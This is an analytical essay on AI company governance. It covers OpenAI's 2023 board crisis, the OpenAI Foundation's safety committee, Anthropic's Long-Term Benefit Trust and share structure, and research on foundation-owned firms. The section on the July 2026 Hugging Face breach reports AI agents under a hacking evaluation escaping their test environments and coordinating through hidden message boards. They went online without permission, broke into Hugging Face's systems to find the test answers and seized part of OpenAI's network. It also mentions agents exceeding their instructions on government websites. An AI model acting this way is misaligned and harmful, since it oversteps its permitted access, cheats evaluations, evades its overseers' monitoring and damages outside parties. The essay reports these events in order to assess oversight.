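Plenty of evidence points to poor preparation. Sutskever said in his deposition that the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced. His memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but he did not recall discussing the interviews with other directors. Most or all of his screenshots came from Murati. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is in such matters. He had also not expected employees to feel strongly about Altman's removal, so he was unprepared for the letter.

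The directors made Murati interim chief executive without making sure that she would defend their decision. Toner testified that Murati wanted the board to "legitimize" the decision, but Toner thought that was partly Murati's job. In Toner's view, Murati was "waiting to see which way the wind would blow" and did not realise "that she was the wind". Murati never told her team that her own complaints had contributed to the dismissal. Murati testified that the board had not followed a process people could trust.

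Because the board had not explained its decision, Altman's supporters could also offer their own explanation. Piedmont Exedra reported that McCauley and other directors heard that Altman and Brockman were telephoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Employees who had been told only that Altman was not "consistently candid" could not judge whether the coup claim was true.

A more careful board could have had lawyers interview the witnesses before it acted, and could have got Murati to commit to explaining the decision to staff. It could also have waited until employees had sold their shares and had less to lose. Microsoft's first public statement supported Murati, which suggests that the company might have accepted a new chief executive if she had stood by the board and the staff had stayed calm.

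However, much of this preparation would have been hard to keep secret. Sutskever withheld the memo from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear. He sent it to the independent directors as a disappearing email because he feared a leak. Interviewing a dozen employees or warning Microsoft early might have alerted Altman weeks before the vote. The directors depended on people who worked for Altman to inform them and to carry out their decision. Some of their mistakes therefore came from the board's position as well as from inexperience.

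A better explanation might not have been enough either. Murati and Sutskever knew the complaints against Altman better than almost anyone, yet both signed the letter demanding his return. This is the best evidence that even a careful board would have lost, but it isn't decisive. By the time they signed, OpenAI seemed close to collapse, and it might never have reached that point if the board had handled the dismissal better. A single defeat with so many avoidable mistakes cannot show that every such board would lose, but it does suggest that a board in this position can succeed only if it makes very few mistakes.

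More evidence about the letter would help show whether money or the directors' poor explanation mattered more. If employees with large unsold holdings were much more likely to sign than colleagues with few or no shares, money probably did. The times of the signatures would show how many people signed before they knew Microsoft would hire them. Messages between Thrive and OpenAI's employees might show whether anyone told employees the share sale depended on Altman's return. Without such records, nobody can tell how many of the 700 would have stayed if the directors had published their reasons on the first day.

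A second conflict would be more informative, especially one over something smaller than a chief executive's job. Dismissing a popular founder is among the hardest decisions for employees to accept, whereas a three-month delay to one product leaves the leadership in place and most of the company's value intact. If a board gave clear evidence for such a delay and employees or investors still forced it to back down, the pessimistic reading would be much more convincing. OpenAI's board had no separate safety committee in 2023. Since before the 2025 restructuring, its successor has had one that can halt a release, so the board can now intervene without dismissing anyone.

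## Has the OpenAI Foundation restrained OpenAI since 2025?

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) has twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified to this on May 12, 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript, in which he added that the committee's frequent requests for information or more data before its final review had also caused delays. He said the company had not pushed back.

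His testimony is the best public evidence that the Foundation restrains OpenAI, but Not For Private Gain notes that the public doesn't know when or why the committee used its authority. The dates matter because the SSC could already delay releases before the October 2025 restructuring, so one or both requests may have come before the Foundation existed in its present form.

The reasons for any delay matter because Kolter reads the committee's job broadly. In an interview that Fortune (2025) published soon after the restructuring, he said it covered "the entire swath of safety and security issues" that widely used AI systems raise, not only threats to human survival. Under that description, the committee might have held back a model for two months because it could help someone make a weapon, or for two days because it gave poor answers to distressed users.

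The delays that followed the committee's requests for data are even harder to interpret. If the committee asks for the results of an unfinished test, the launch may slip by a few days without the model becoming any safer. But if the request leads engineers to run a test they had skipped, and the test exposes a serious flaw, the committee may have prevented harm.

The lack of pushback could mean that managers accept the committee's authority, which would be a big change from November 2023. It could also mean that the delays were short and did the company little harm, so nobody had much reason to object. Kolter described no case in which the committee and the managers disagreed and the committee won.

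### The Hugging Face breach

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 tested the SSC's oversight of models before their release. OpenAI was measuring how well its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own) could hack. The agents escaped their isolated test environments, worked together, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for the answers to the test.

The most capable model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. The SSC's clearest power, to halt a release, would therefore not have applied, and the committee would have had to rely on its vaguer authority over how the company develops models.

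The table combines the dates in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) with those in Not For Private Gain's audit.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 12 | Began leaving messages for one another during training | No known response |
| Late May | Reached the internet without permission | One internal team noticed some of the messages and the internet access |
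| June 27 | Continued to misuse an internal service | Responders linked suspicious activity to a test, but advised that stopping it "was not required" |
| July 4–7 | Overloaded the service until it failed | Security staff repaired it, and the tests resumed |
| July 11–12 | Broke into Hugging Face's systems | No known response |
| July 19–21 | Gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network | An alert led to an investigation, which connected the agents to Hugging Face; OpenAI then told the public |

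Some employees therefore knew about part of the problem more than six weeks before the break-in. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July outage didn't know that agents had built a message board or understand why it mattered. The repair happened to erase the message board, but the agents soon built another. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

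OpenAI also had software that checks a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct, but did not run it on these tests. The company later estimated that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems.

The public record of the SSC's involvement begins only after the break-in. On July 21, OpenAI said it was regularly briefing the committee on new security controls. On July 24, a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company's review had "oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI also promised to discuss the completed review with the committee. But the company's main public account of the incident, from August 26, does not mention the SSC, even where it explains how the warnings failed to reach the right people.

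OpenAI has not said whether anyone told Kolter about the warnings in May, the advice in June or the decision to resume testing in July. If somebody did, the committee had the information and let the tests continue. It is more likely that nobody told him and the committee lacked the information it needed, because some of the leaders handling the outage had not received it either.

Even without a warning, the committee could have asked which internal tests ran without monitoring. The question was obvious because OpenAI had written publicly in March that it was important to monitor its internal agents. A full-time SSC employee might have spent a week finding the answer, but part-time directors would probably have had to think of the question themselves and then trust the managers' reply.

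Not For Private Gain argues that the breach raises doubts about whether OpenAI follows the rule that directors must consider only the mission on safety issues. The evidence for this is weak, because nothing public shows that any director took part in the decisions about these tests or that anyone continued them to save money. OpenAI says its employees did not understand what they were seeing. But a company would prefer to give that explanation, and the outside investigators, METR and Redwood Research, were assessing the models' behaviour, not the committee's.

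### Who ordered the training pauses?

OpenAI paused some of its work on new models in the weeks after the breach, and again in September. The public evidence suggests that management, rather than the Foundation, ordered both pauses.

Immediately after the breach, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It later paused reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It also postponed its largest planned training run. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company had first mentioned pausing some work earlier in August, after assessing how dangerous the hacking abilities of its Astra model might be.

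The August 18 announcement describes all of this as the company's decision and mentions no order from the SSC. Sam Altman did the same, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if its models' abilities advanced faster than its safety work, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's own Preparedness Framework called for a halt to development if a model reached the "Critical" level of danger. Managers could have slowed the work under that rule without instruction from the Foundation.

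OpenAI restarted its largest training run on August 28. In *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI had meant to add safeguards for such models to the framework before any model reached that level, and had still not done so. The SSC could have asked the company to finish the new rules before restarting the run. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the SSC did, or whether it reviewed the restart.

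OpenAI announced the second pause on September 25. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, an Associated Press report, says the company had disclosed hours earlier that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which agents searching federal government websites had gone beyond their instructions. OpenAI later said that the pause ran from September 20 to October 1 and that a research model had gained limited internet access. By those dates, the pause began five days before OpenAI announced it.

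The company again presented the pause as its own decision, saying it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". There is no known public statement that the SSC ordered it. Paul Christiano joined the committee on September 9, eleven days before this pause began. He may have argued for it, but the timing alone is not evidence that he did.

OpenAI's new procedures give employees the first chance to stop a dangerous run. When the monitoring software raises its most serious alert, safety, security and research staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A committee of part-time directors could not respond that quickly, but it could decide whether to allow a restart, since that decision might wait for several days. OpenAI promised clearer rules about who may approve restarts, but did not say in its August account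 whether the SSC must agree.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. These documents would give the SSC something specific to review, but they would help it only if OpenAI had to send them before the run resumed and someone working for the committee could judge them.

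### Directors and staff

Until September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the Foundation who did not also sit on the company's board. Christiano is the second, so nine of the eleven directors sit on both boards.

Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend, from 2017 to 2021. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit working on the same problem. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level, and listed slowing development among the measures companies could take.

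A director with these beliefs has a strong motive to intervene. Christiano also wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the SSC's other members, the board and OpenAI's leaders took the danger. He stressed that by joining he was neither endorsing nor criticising OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge the company by behaviour and results they can verify.

Christiano is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government office that evaluates AI models. The OpenAI Foundation said that in that role he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. As written, these terms limit his government work and leave him free to take part in the SSC's decisions about OpenAI. They also deprive the government of his help in evaluating any company's models.

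Christiano's appointment probably did not give the SSC a majority of directors from outside the company's board. The committee had four members in November 2025. If all four stayed, Christiano became the fifth, and three of the five also sit on the company's board. Those three can be useful because they know the company's plans and can raise the committee's concerns at board meetings. But Kolter and Christiano would need support from at least one of them to win a vote.

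The committee also seems to have little staff support. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, nearly five months after the restructuring. The announced hires included Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, to lead its work on AI resilience, and Jacob Trefethen, an experienced science grant-maker, to lead its work on curing diseases. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any employee worked mainly on overseeing OpenAI. As of September, the Foundation also had no chief executive to press the company for answers between board meetings.

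Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, indicated at the Musk trial that the nonprofit had no staff for AI safety research. He called it a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". His answer was reasonable about research, and even Not For Private Gain accepts that the Foundation's job is not to do safety research itself. But Taylor's description leaves out the Foundation's other job of checking whether the company ensures safety.

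The shortage of staff may be the Foundation's choice, because its board decides how much help it can reasonably demand from the company. If the SSC has no engineers, it may never have asked for any. Engineers borrowed from the company would help the committee understand test results, but an engineer who expects to return to her old team may hesitate to criticise her manager's work.

### What the audits found

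Not For Private Gain's September 2026 audit checked 20 commitments in the restructuring agreements.

| Verdict | Number | Examples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Compliant | 5 | The Foundation keeps its Class N stock; the SSC can require safeguards and delays |
| Presumed compliant | 8 | Leaders meet the attorneys general; directors attend training on their duties |
| Partially compliant | 1 | OpenAI reduces risks to teenagers and others |
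| Potentially noncompliant | 3 | Directors consider only the mission on safety; the company gives the Foundation enough staff and resources |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 | The company publishes an annual report; the Foundation appoints a second director who is not on the company's board |

"Presumed compliant" mostly means that the auditors knew of no breach, because OpenAI had published little that would let them check. They could confirm compliance with only a quarter of the commitments. Christiano's appointment has since met another, which was not yet due when they audited. The auditors had opposed the restructuring, but they gave OpenAI credit where they could, including for the delays that Kolter described.

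The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published in October 2026, is harsher. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also accuses the company of removing safety from its mission and dissolving four safety teams over about two years, including the Preparedness team just before the breach.

Both safety accusations need qualification. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies disbanding the Preparedness team. Not For Private Gain also judged that OpenAI had kept its promise to leave the nonprofit's mission unchanged. The two groups agree about the board, where anyone can check how many directors are shared.

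OpenAI's account of the same year mainly describes the company's actions. It paused training, moved employees to safety work and expanded its monitoring, which it estimated would add roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. It said the new security requirements had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. These facts do not rebut the critics' main complaint that the Foundation does too little to oversee the company, because a company can spend heavily on safety even when its overseer is weak.

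The company's first annual report on its mission could fill some of the gaps. It was due around the end of October 2026, a year after the restructuring, and OpenAI had not published it when Not For Private Gain completed its audit in September. The group asked OpenAI to explain what the SSC knew before the breach, when the committee had delayed models, and whether it had reviewed OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon. The agreements require OpenAI to report on progress towards the mission but not to answer these questions, so it could write mostly about medical grants and still claim to have complied.

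The attorneys general have more power to get answers. California's attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face breach, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, also demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic in October. Investigators would learn much more about the Foundation if they asked for the SSC's minutes and the warnings its members received, rather than examining only the company's security failures. The public does not know how often the attorneys general meet OpenAI's leaders or what they discuss.

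### Influence, agreement or inactivity?

The Foundation may have left little public evidence of its influence because managers consult the SSC early and fix whatever it is likely to object to, so it rarely needs to make a formal request. The delays that followed the committee's requests for data fit this explanation. If it is right, OpenAI's records should show managers changing their plans after the committee's questions, sometimes in ways they had previously resisted. Without such records, the explanation is weak, because a committee that did nothing would also leave no public trace.

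Alternatively, the Foundation and management may have agreed. Altman told the United Nations Security Council on September 23 that no level of catastrophic AI risk was acceptable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). According to the dates OpenAI later gave, the second pause had already begun. In August, OpenAI also kept its largest training run on hold after Anthropic said it did not need to pause its own most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its safety report.

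Managers may also not have pushed back against the SSC because they already agreed with it. If so, the committee's requests should mostly repeat what the company's internal Safety Advisory Group had already recommended, and the Foundation would have added little restraint of its own so far. It might still act if managers became less cautious, but its cooperation with cautious managers is weak evidence that it would.

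The SSC may also have been inactive because its members had too little time, knew too little or trusted the managers too much. The two formal requests show that it was not completely inactive on releases. It is more plausible that it was inactive on internal testing, since no public evidence shows that it asked about the warning signs before the breach. The minutes of its June and July meetings would help to explain any inactivity. If the committee never heard about the warnings, it needs better information, but if it heard about them and did nothing, it may need different members.

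Each explanation probably fits a different part of the record. The SSC seems to have had some influence over releases, though nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much. Agreement with management is the most likely explanation for the training pauses. The public evidence suggests that the SSC either did not know enough to intervene in the internal tests that led to the breach or did not try.

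## Does Anthropic's trust do better because it has no economic stake?

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. A delay that would cost the OpenAI Foundation billions of dollars would cost them nothing, so they have no reason to let a risky launch go ahead to fund charity. But unlike the OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, the trustees cannot stop a launch themselves. They elect directors, who share the board with founders owning billions of dollars' worth of stock.

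### How the trust works

Anthropic planned for such a body almost from the beginning. The documents for its first major funding round, in 2021, provided for a committee that would elect its first director in 2023. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company worked with outside lawyers between those dates to look for weaknesses in the design, and the committee became a trust with five trustees.

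Anthropic wanted most of its directors to answer to someone besides ordinary stockholders. It called the trust "a different kind of stockholder", because the trust votes but has no money at stake. A director elected by the trustees can lose her seat for ignoring a danger to the public, even if the share price is rising. Anthropic suggested that the trustees could use this power to make sure leaders have good reason to check future models for catastrophic risks, instead of putting being first to launch above everything else.

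The company chose the first five trustees after a year-long search. Since then the trustees have chosen their own successors, which stops managers from picking their own overseers. Managers still have input, however. Under the 2023 terms that Morley and colleagues described, the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive about appointments. Zinner reports that the 2026 prospectus requires the trustees to give advance notice to a board committee.

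Trustees serve one-year terms, with no limit on the number of terms. The trustees can therefore drop a colleague who is passive, but they can just as easily drop one who keeps objecting to the company's plans. They could do this within a year, without anyone having to show that she did something wrong.

The trust gained its power over the board in stages. It was to elect one of five directors, then two, then three, as time passed or the company raised more money, reaching a majority within four years. Anthropic thought that a young company works better with fewer people to satisfy. It also wanted time to correct an experimental design before the trust controlled the board. The board has grown to seven seats, and the trust has had the right to elect four of them since February 2026.

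### Trustees, directors and empty seats

Four trustees were serving when Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026.

| Trustee | Background | Joined |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neil Buddy Shah (chair) | Head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; former managing director of GiveWell, which evaluates charities | 2023 |
| Richard Fontaine | Head of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank | 2025 |
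| Ben Bernanke | Former chairman of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank | Summer 2026 |
| Christopher Stubbs | Harvard physicist who advises the US government on defence and technology | October 2026 |
| Vacant | | Since August 2026 |

None of the trustees has made a career in AI safety research, although Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the draft prospectus for the listing, lists AI safety first among the fields in which trustees are meant to have expertise. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of the original trustees, but he left in April 2024. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that the trust looks like a body for good governance, not AI safety.

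The directors Anthropic's trustees have chosen are not AI safety specialists either. Reed Hastings co-founded Netflix, Vas Narasimhan runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell is a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors. Their backgrounds weaken a reply Anthropic could make, that the trustees don't need skill in testing models because their job is to choose directors. If a test gives a worrying but ambiguous result, the director best able to interpret it is probably Dario Amodei, the chief executive and a former AI researcher, who may also want to launch the model.

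The trust has often been short of trustees. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, left in December 2023, and the trustees filled neither his seat nor Christiano's until Fontaine joined in 2025. In January 2026 Anthropic announced that two more of the original five were leaving and that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, was joining. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Cuéllar left the trust in August to become the company's first chief global affairs officer.

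Having no financial stake in the company evidently does not prevent a trustee from going to work for it. Nothing suggests that Cuéllar was lenient towards Anthropic while he was a trustee. But a trustee who hoped for such a job would have a reason not to annoy the people who could offer it, even if she owned no shares.

An empty seat on the company's board matters more than one on the trust. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous loops (2026), the trust's fourth board seat had been vacant since Jay Kreps, a technology executive, resigned in May 2026. Narasimhan had joined the board on April 14, so by this account the trust's directors held a majority for little more than five weeks.

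Kreps's departure left the board with three directors elected by the trust and three elected by other stockholders. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The vacancy therefore moved the deciding vote from the trust's directors to Dario Amodei, the chief executive they were supposed to oversee. The trustees could have prevented this by electing a fourth director, but they had not done so by October 7, less than three weeks before the company filed its S-1.

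### The share classes

Anthropic's charter created five classes of stock for the listing. Its Class N is unrelated to the OpenAI stock of the same name.

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| T | The trust (one share) | Elects and removes four of the seven directors | None |
| F | A company that the seven founders own (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
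| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | None |
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Strategic partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires them | Yes, the same as Class A |

The general vote elects the three directors the trust does not choose. The founders' Class F share is enough to win that vote by itself, and selling more stock to the public cannot dilute it. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust and the founders together can elect the whole board.

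The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* reported that the extra votes were meant to help protect the founders from outside shareholders. The trust is supposed to resist the same pressure, but the founders, unlike the trustees, have a great deal of money in the company. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $21 billion at November 20's closing price. A 5% fall in the share price would cost each of them about $1 billion.

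Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this stock. The pledge reduces what they personally gain from a high share price, but it gives them the same charitable motive for growth that the OpenAI Foundation's directors have.

The founders vote the Class F share as a group. If most of them cannot agree, its votes divide in the same proportions as those of the Class A holders. For example, if 70% of the Class A votes favour a proposal, 70% of the Class F votes do too, and the proposal passes. Disagreement among the founders would therefore let the investors decide, although the share was meant to keep them out. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that Dario Amodei would have some extra influence over the result because he votes the shares of two charities.

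The Class F share disappears if the number of founders still at Anthropic, out of the original seven, stays below three for 90 days. Class A holders would then elect the three directors outside the trust's control. The trust's share has no expiry date, and Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

### Who can overrule the trust?

The 2023 terms allowed three ways to change the trust's powers. The trustees could agree on a change with the stockholders. Until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board, the trustees could also agree on a change with the company's directors. Under the failsafe, a large majority of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent.

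The failsafe reportedly required 75% of the voting power at first and 85% later. Stockholders who refused to join the others could therefore save the trust with just over 25% of the votes at first, and just over 15% later. Anthropic raised the requirement as the trust gained power because it expected to know more by then about how well the design worked, and because the stakes would be higher.

The company's charter did not contain the failsafe. In the September 2026 version, which loops examined, the trust's share could be converted into common stock only with the trust's consent. Any way of overruling the trustees therefore had to be in the trust agreement, which was not public. A voting agreement between the trust and other parties was also unpublished, and loops noted that it might limit whom the trust could elect.

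Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust arrangement. The founders' share of the general vote has since left outside investors with less than half, so they cannot win such a vote without the founders' support, whatever majority the rules require. Amazon and Google, the largest strategic partners, owned 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic's stock after the listing, but their Class N shares do not vote on general matters.

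The trust is more exposed to people inside the company. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as allowing the founders to overrule the trust if the employees join them. The employees would presumably act through their Class E stock, which Popular AI says carries votes on "specified protections". The old figures of 75% and 85% predate Class E and Class F, so they do not show how much employee support the founders would need.

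On this reading, a hostile group of investors could not dismantle the trust to raise profits, which removes one of the oldest complaints about it. But the trust is supposed to restrain managers as well as investors, and the founders are the senior managers and hold the largest block of votes. Whether they can overrule the trust depends on their own employees, many of whom probably own shares too.

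### A launch that the founders want

Suppose Anthropic has developed the model that might help an amateur break into water plants. The directors the trust elected want to hold it back for three months. Dario Amodei and his sister Daniela, who is Anthropic's president and chairs the board, want to launch it now, and the remaining director agrees with them.

If all seven seats are full, the trust's directors win by four votes to three. The founders' 50.1% does not help them at this stage, because the board oversees management and a launch does not normally need a stockholder vote. If Dario Amodei launched the model anyway, the same four directors could dismiss him as chief executive.

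If one of the trust's seats is empty, the vote is three to three. Amodei can then break the tie in favour of the launch, if the old tie-break rule survived the listing. The trustees could elect a fourth director, but they might not have time before the launch to find a suitable person, check for conflicts of interest and explain the test results.

One doubtful director could also defeat the delay. The trustees can remove her, but according to the S-1 they have no authority over daily management or strategy, so they cannot order the delay themselves. They would have to find a replacement who agreed with them and hope the board voted again in time. Zinner adds that one of the trust's four seats requires additional approval. If somebody outside the trust gives that approval, the trustees can be sure of filling only three of the seven seats.

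Founders who lost the board vote could ask employees to help them overrule the trust. A formal vote in a listed company usually takes weeks to arrange, so the model would probably stay off the market at least that long, and engineers might make good progress on repairing it. The founders would also have to explain publicly why they wanted to take power away from their own safety trust, which could embarrass them with customers and regulators.

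At OpenAI in 2023, employees had no vote and got their way by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees could make the same threat, and the founders could also ask employees for their votes. But the employees might refuse to back the founders, since many presumably joined Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. If they supported the delay, the trust's directors would be in a much stronger position than OpenAI's board was.

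### The Public Benefit Fund

The trust has no money to give away. Anthropic set up a separate Public Benefit Fund for that purpose in October 2026 and put 846.8 million Class N shares into it, about 5% of the company. The shares were worth about $75 billion at the closing price on November 20. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or pay particular groups of people directly. Kahn gives the example of workers who have lost their jobs to AI. The fund is not allowed to use its shares for lobbying or political donations.

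The fund is a limited liability company that Anthropic wholly owns, so Anthropic controls it. In an enterprise foundation, the assets would instead go to an independent charity with its own board. An attorney general's powers over charities would not normally cover the fund. The trustees can influence it only by giving advice and choosing directors. Anthropic says it chose this form so that the fund can make several kinds of payment, not only grants to charities.

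The company's board may also add another 2% of the shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50% above a set baseline. If Anthropic were worth $1 trillion at the baseline, a 5% fund would be worth $50 billion. After a 50% rise, a 7% fund would be worth $105 billion, so the money available for good causes would more than double.

This also gives all the directors, including those the trust elected, some charitable motive for growth. The effect is probably weaker at Anthropic, because the fund owns a small part of the company and its directors have many other things to consider. Still, a director who wanted to help displaced workers could see a delayed launch as a loss for those workers, even though the trustees who elected her had nothing to gain from the launch.

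### How much the missing stake helps

In the model of a delayed release, a guardian with no shares orders a delay for almost any risk to outsiders. Anthropic's trustees are unlikely to do the same, because the trust's purpose requires them, like the company's directors, to weigh profits as well as the mission. OpenAI's overseers have more money at stake, but they face a stricter legal rule against considering that money when they decide safety issues.

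Anthropic's trustees still have fewer conflicts of interest than the OpenAI Foundation's directors. A trustee can support a costly delay without reducing her own institution's wealth or opposing plans that she approved as a company director. This advantage is weaker for the directors the trustees elect, because the rule that trustees must be financially disinterested does not by itself cover those directors.

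The trust also depends on the company for information. The trustees have the right to ask for documents, and they receive advance notice of certain major actions. loops gives the examples of transferring a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. The trustees could learn from such a notice that Anthropic was handing a powerful model to someone else, but perhaps not that it was about to launch one with a serious flaw. To learn of a flaw, they would depend on their directors, who depend on the managers.

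Anthropic has enough money to survive a short delay. By Mowshowitz's count, it had $131 billion on hand before the listing. Zinner reports that about $70.7 billion of its contractual commitments comes due in the year after September 30, 2026. An investor who threatened to withhold money for a few months would therefore have much less power over Anthropic than SoftBank had over OpenAI.

A long pause would be harder to sustain. Anthropic has committed roughly $900 billion over a longer period, nearly all of it to computing power and infrastructure, and it can pay only if its revenue keeps growing. Rijo reports that Google can make $30 billion of funding depend on revenue targets, so Anthropic could lose both sales and financing if it paused. Zinner cautions that the existence of suppliers' contractual rights is not evidence that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

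The founders may also resist a long pause for safety reasons. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as showing that Anthropic will not slow down on its own, and that its business plan depends on using AI to build better AI before its rivals do. The founders have long believed that Anthropic can lead on safety only if it also leads in technology and sales. A director who shares that belief will usually vote with the managers, whether or not she owns shares.

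Anthropic can fairly argue that the trust can be useful without winning open disputes. If trustees choose directors who take safety seriously, and managers know that those directors could outvote them, the managers may drop a dangerous plan before it reaches the board. In 2023, Anthropic called the trust an experiment and said the company was not ready to offer it as an example to others.

Critics complain that the experiment has produced no public result. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argues that Anthropic has never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders dislike. The founders' share has weakened this argument about outside investors, but the same doubt remains about the founders. Neither the trustees nor their directors are publicly known to have stopped anything the founders wanted. Zico Kolter has at least testified that the OpenAI Foundation's committee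 twice asked for a delay.

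## What do foundation-owned companies in other industries show?

Foundations have run large companies in northern Europe for generations, so researchers can follow their behaviour over decades, which is not yet possible with OpenAI or Anthropic. In Denmark, foundations control a quarter of the 100 largest companies and 70% of the stock market by value, according to Hansmann and Thomsen. Researchers have mostly studied whether these companies make as much money as others, and much less often whether their owners ever give up money to protect other people.

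Hansmann and Thomsen report that, from 1982 to 2008, foundation-owned Danish companies earned about the same return on equity as family-owned and widely held ones, and that their profits fluctuated less. Economists using standard theory would expect poor results, because they would expect the foundations' directors to tolerate lazy or wasteful managers. The directors earn a fixed fee that averages about $13,000 a year, no outsider can normally dismiss them, and nobody can buy the company without their consent.

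### Profits, debt and survival

A more recent study looked beyond Denmark and found that foundation-owned companies performed better. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) compared listed foundation-controlled companies with family-owned and investor-owned companies of similar size in the same industries. Its main sample covered 296 companies from 2001 to 2020, about a third of them foundation-owned. The foundation-owned companies' annual return on assets was 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points higher. Investors also valued them more highly, by about half the value of their assets, so a foundation-owned company with $10 billion of assets would typically have a market value about $5 billion higher than a similar company with the same assets.

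*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared the time horizons of 394 foundation-owned Danish companies with those of about 50,000 others between 2003 and 2012.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated chance of surviving beyond 40 years | 30% | 10% |
| Share of assets paid for by owners' money, not debt | 52% | 42% |
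| Index of long-term behaviour, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

The difference in debt remained when the researchers allowed for size, industry and profitability, but it was smaller against family firms (6 percentage points) than against all companies (11). The difference in the index, which combines nine accounting measures such as investment, job cuts and the length of loans, is tiny, so foundation ownership seems to affect how a company finances itself more than how it operates.

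Foundation-owned companies also kept their top managers longer. With other factors held equal, they lost about seven fewer managers a year per 100 companies than other companies did. But a loss-making year led to about 11 extra departures per 100 foundation-owned companies, compared with about three per 100 others, which was enough to eliminate the usual difference. The data do not distinguish dismissals from resignations, and the stronger reaction to losses was not statistically significant among large companies. Still, foundation owners appear willing to intervene when a company loses money, though they otherwise seem to leave managers alone.

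### How much is selection?

Founders choose which companies to give to foundations, and few would want to be remembered for a failing one. A founder might make the gift about 30 years after starting the company, when many weaker companies have already closed. Foundation-owned companies would therefore have a better survival record even if the foundations did nothing.

Thomsen and colleagues checked this by looking only at companies that had reached the age of 30. By the age of 60, 80% of the ordinary companies had disappeared, compared with 30% of the foundation-owned ones. But these figures count many takeovers as deaths, because an investor-owned company that a rival buys at a high price disappears from the records just as a bankrupt one does. Foundations usually refuse to sell, and many of their charters forbid it, so part of their companies' survival advantage comes from that refusal.

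Takeovers also distort the older comparisons of profits. Foreign buyers often acquire the most successful investor-owned Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the data. The foundation-owned companies stay in, so the comparisons may understate how profitable investor-owned companies are.

Schröder and Thomsen doubt that selection explains their results. The foundations in their sample had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders could predict profits that far ahead. Unusually high profits also tend to fade within about five years as competitors catch up. These are good arguments against the idea that the companies are still profiting from their founders' early success, but weaker ones against the idea that founders who choose a foundation also build careful companies, with habits that outlast them. Schröder and Thomsen conclude only that foundation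 ownership is financially competitive, not that it is inherently better.

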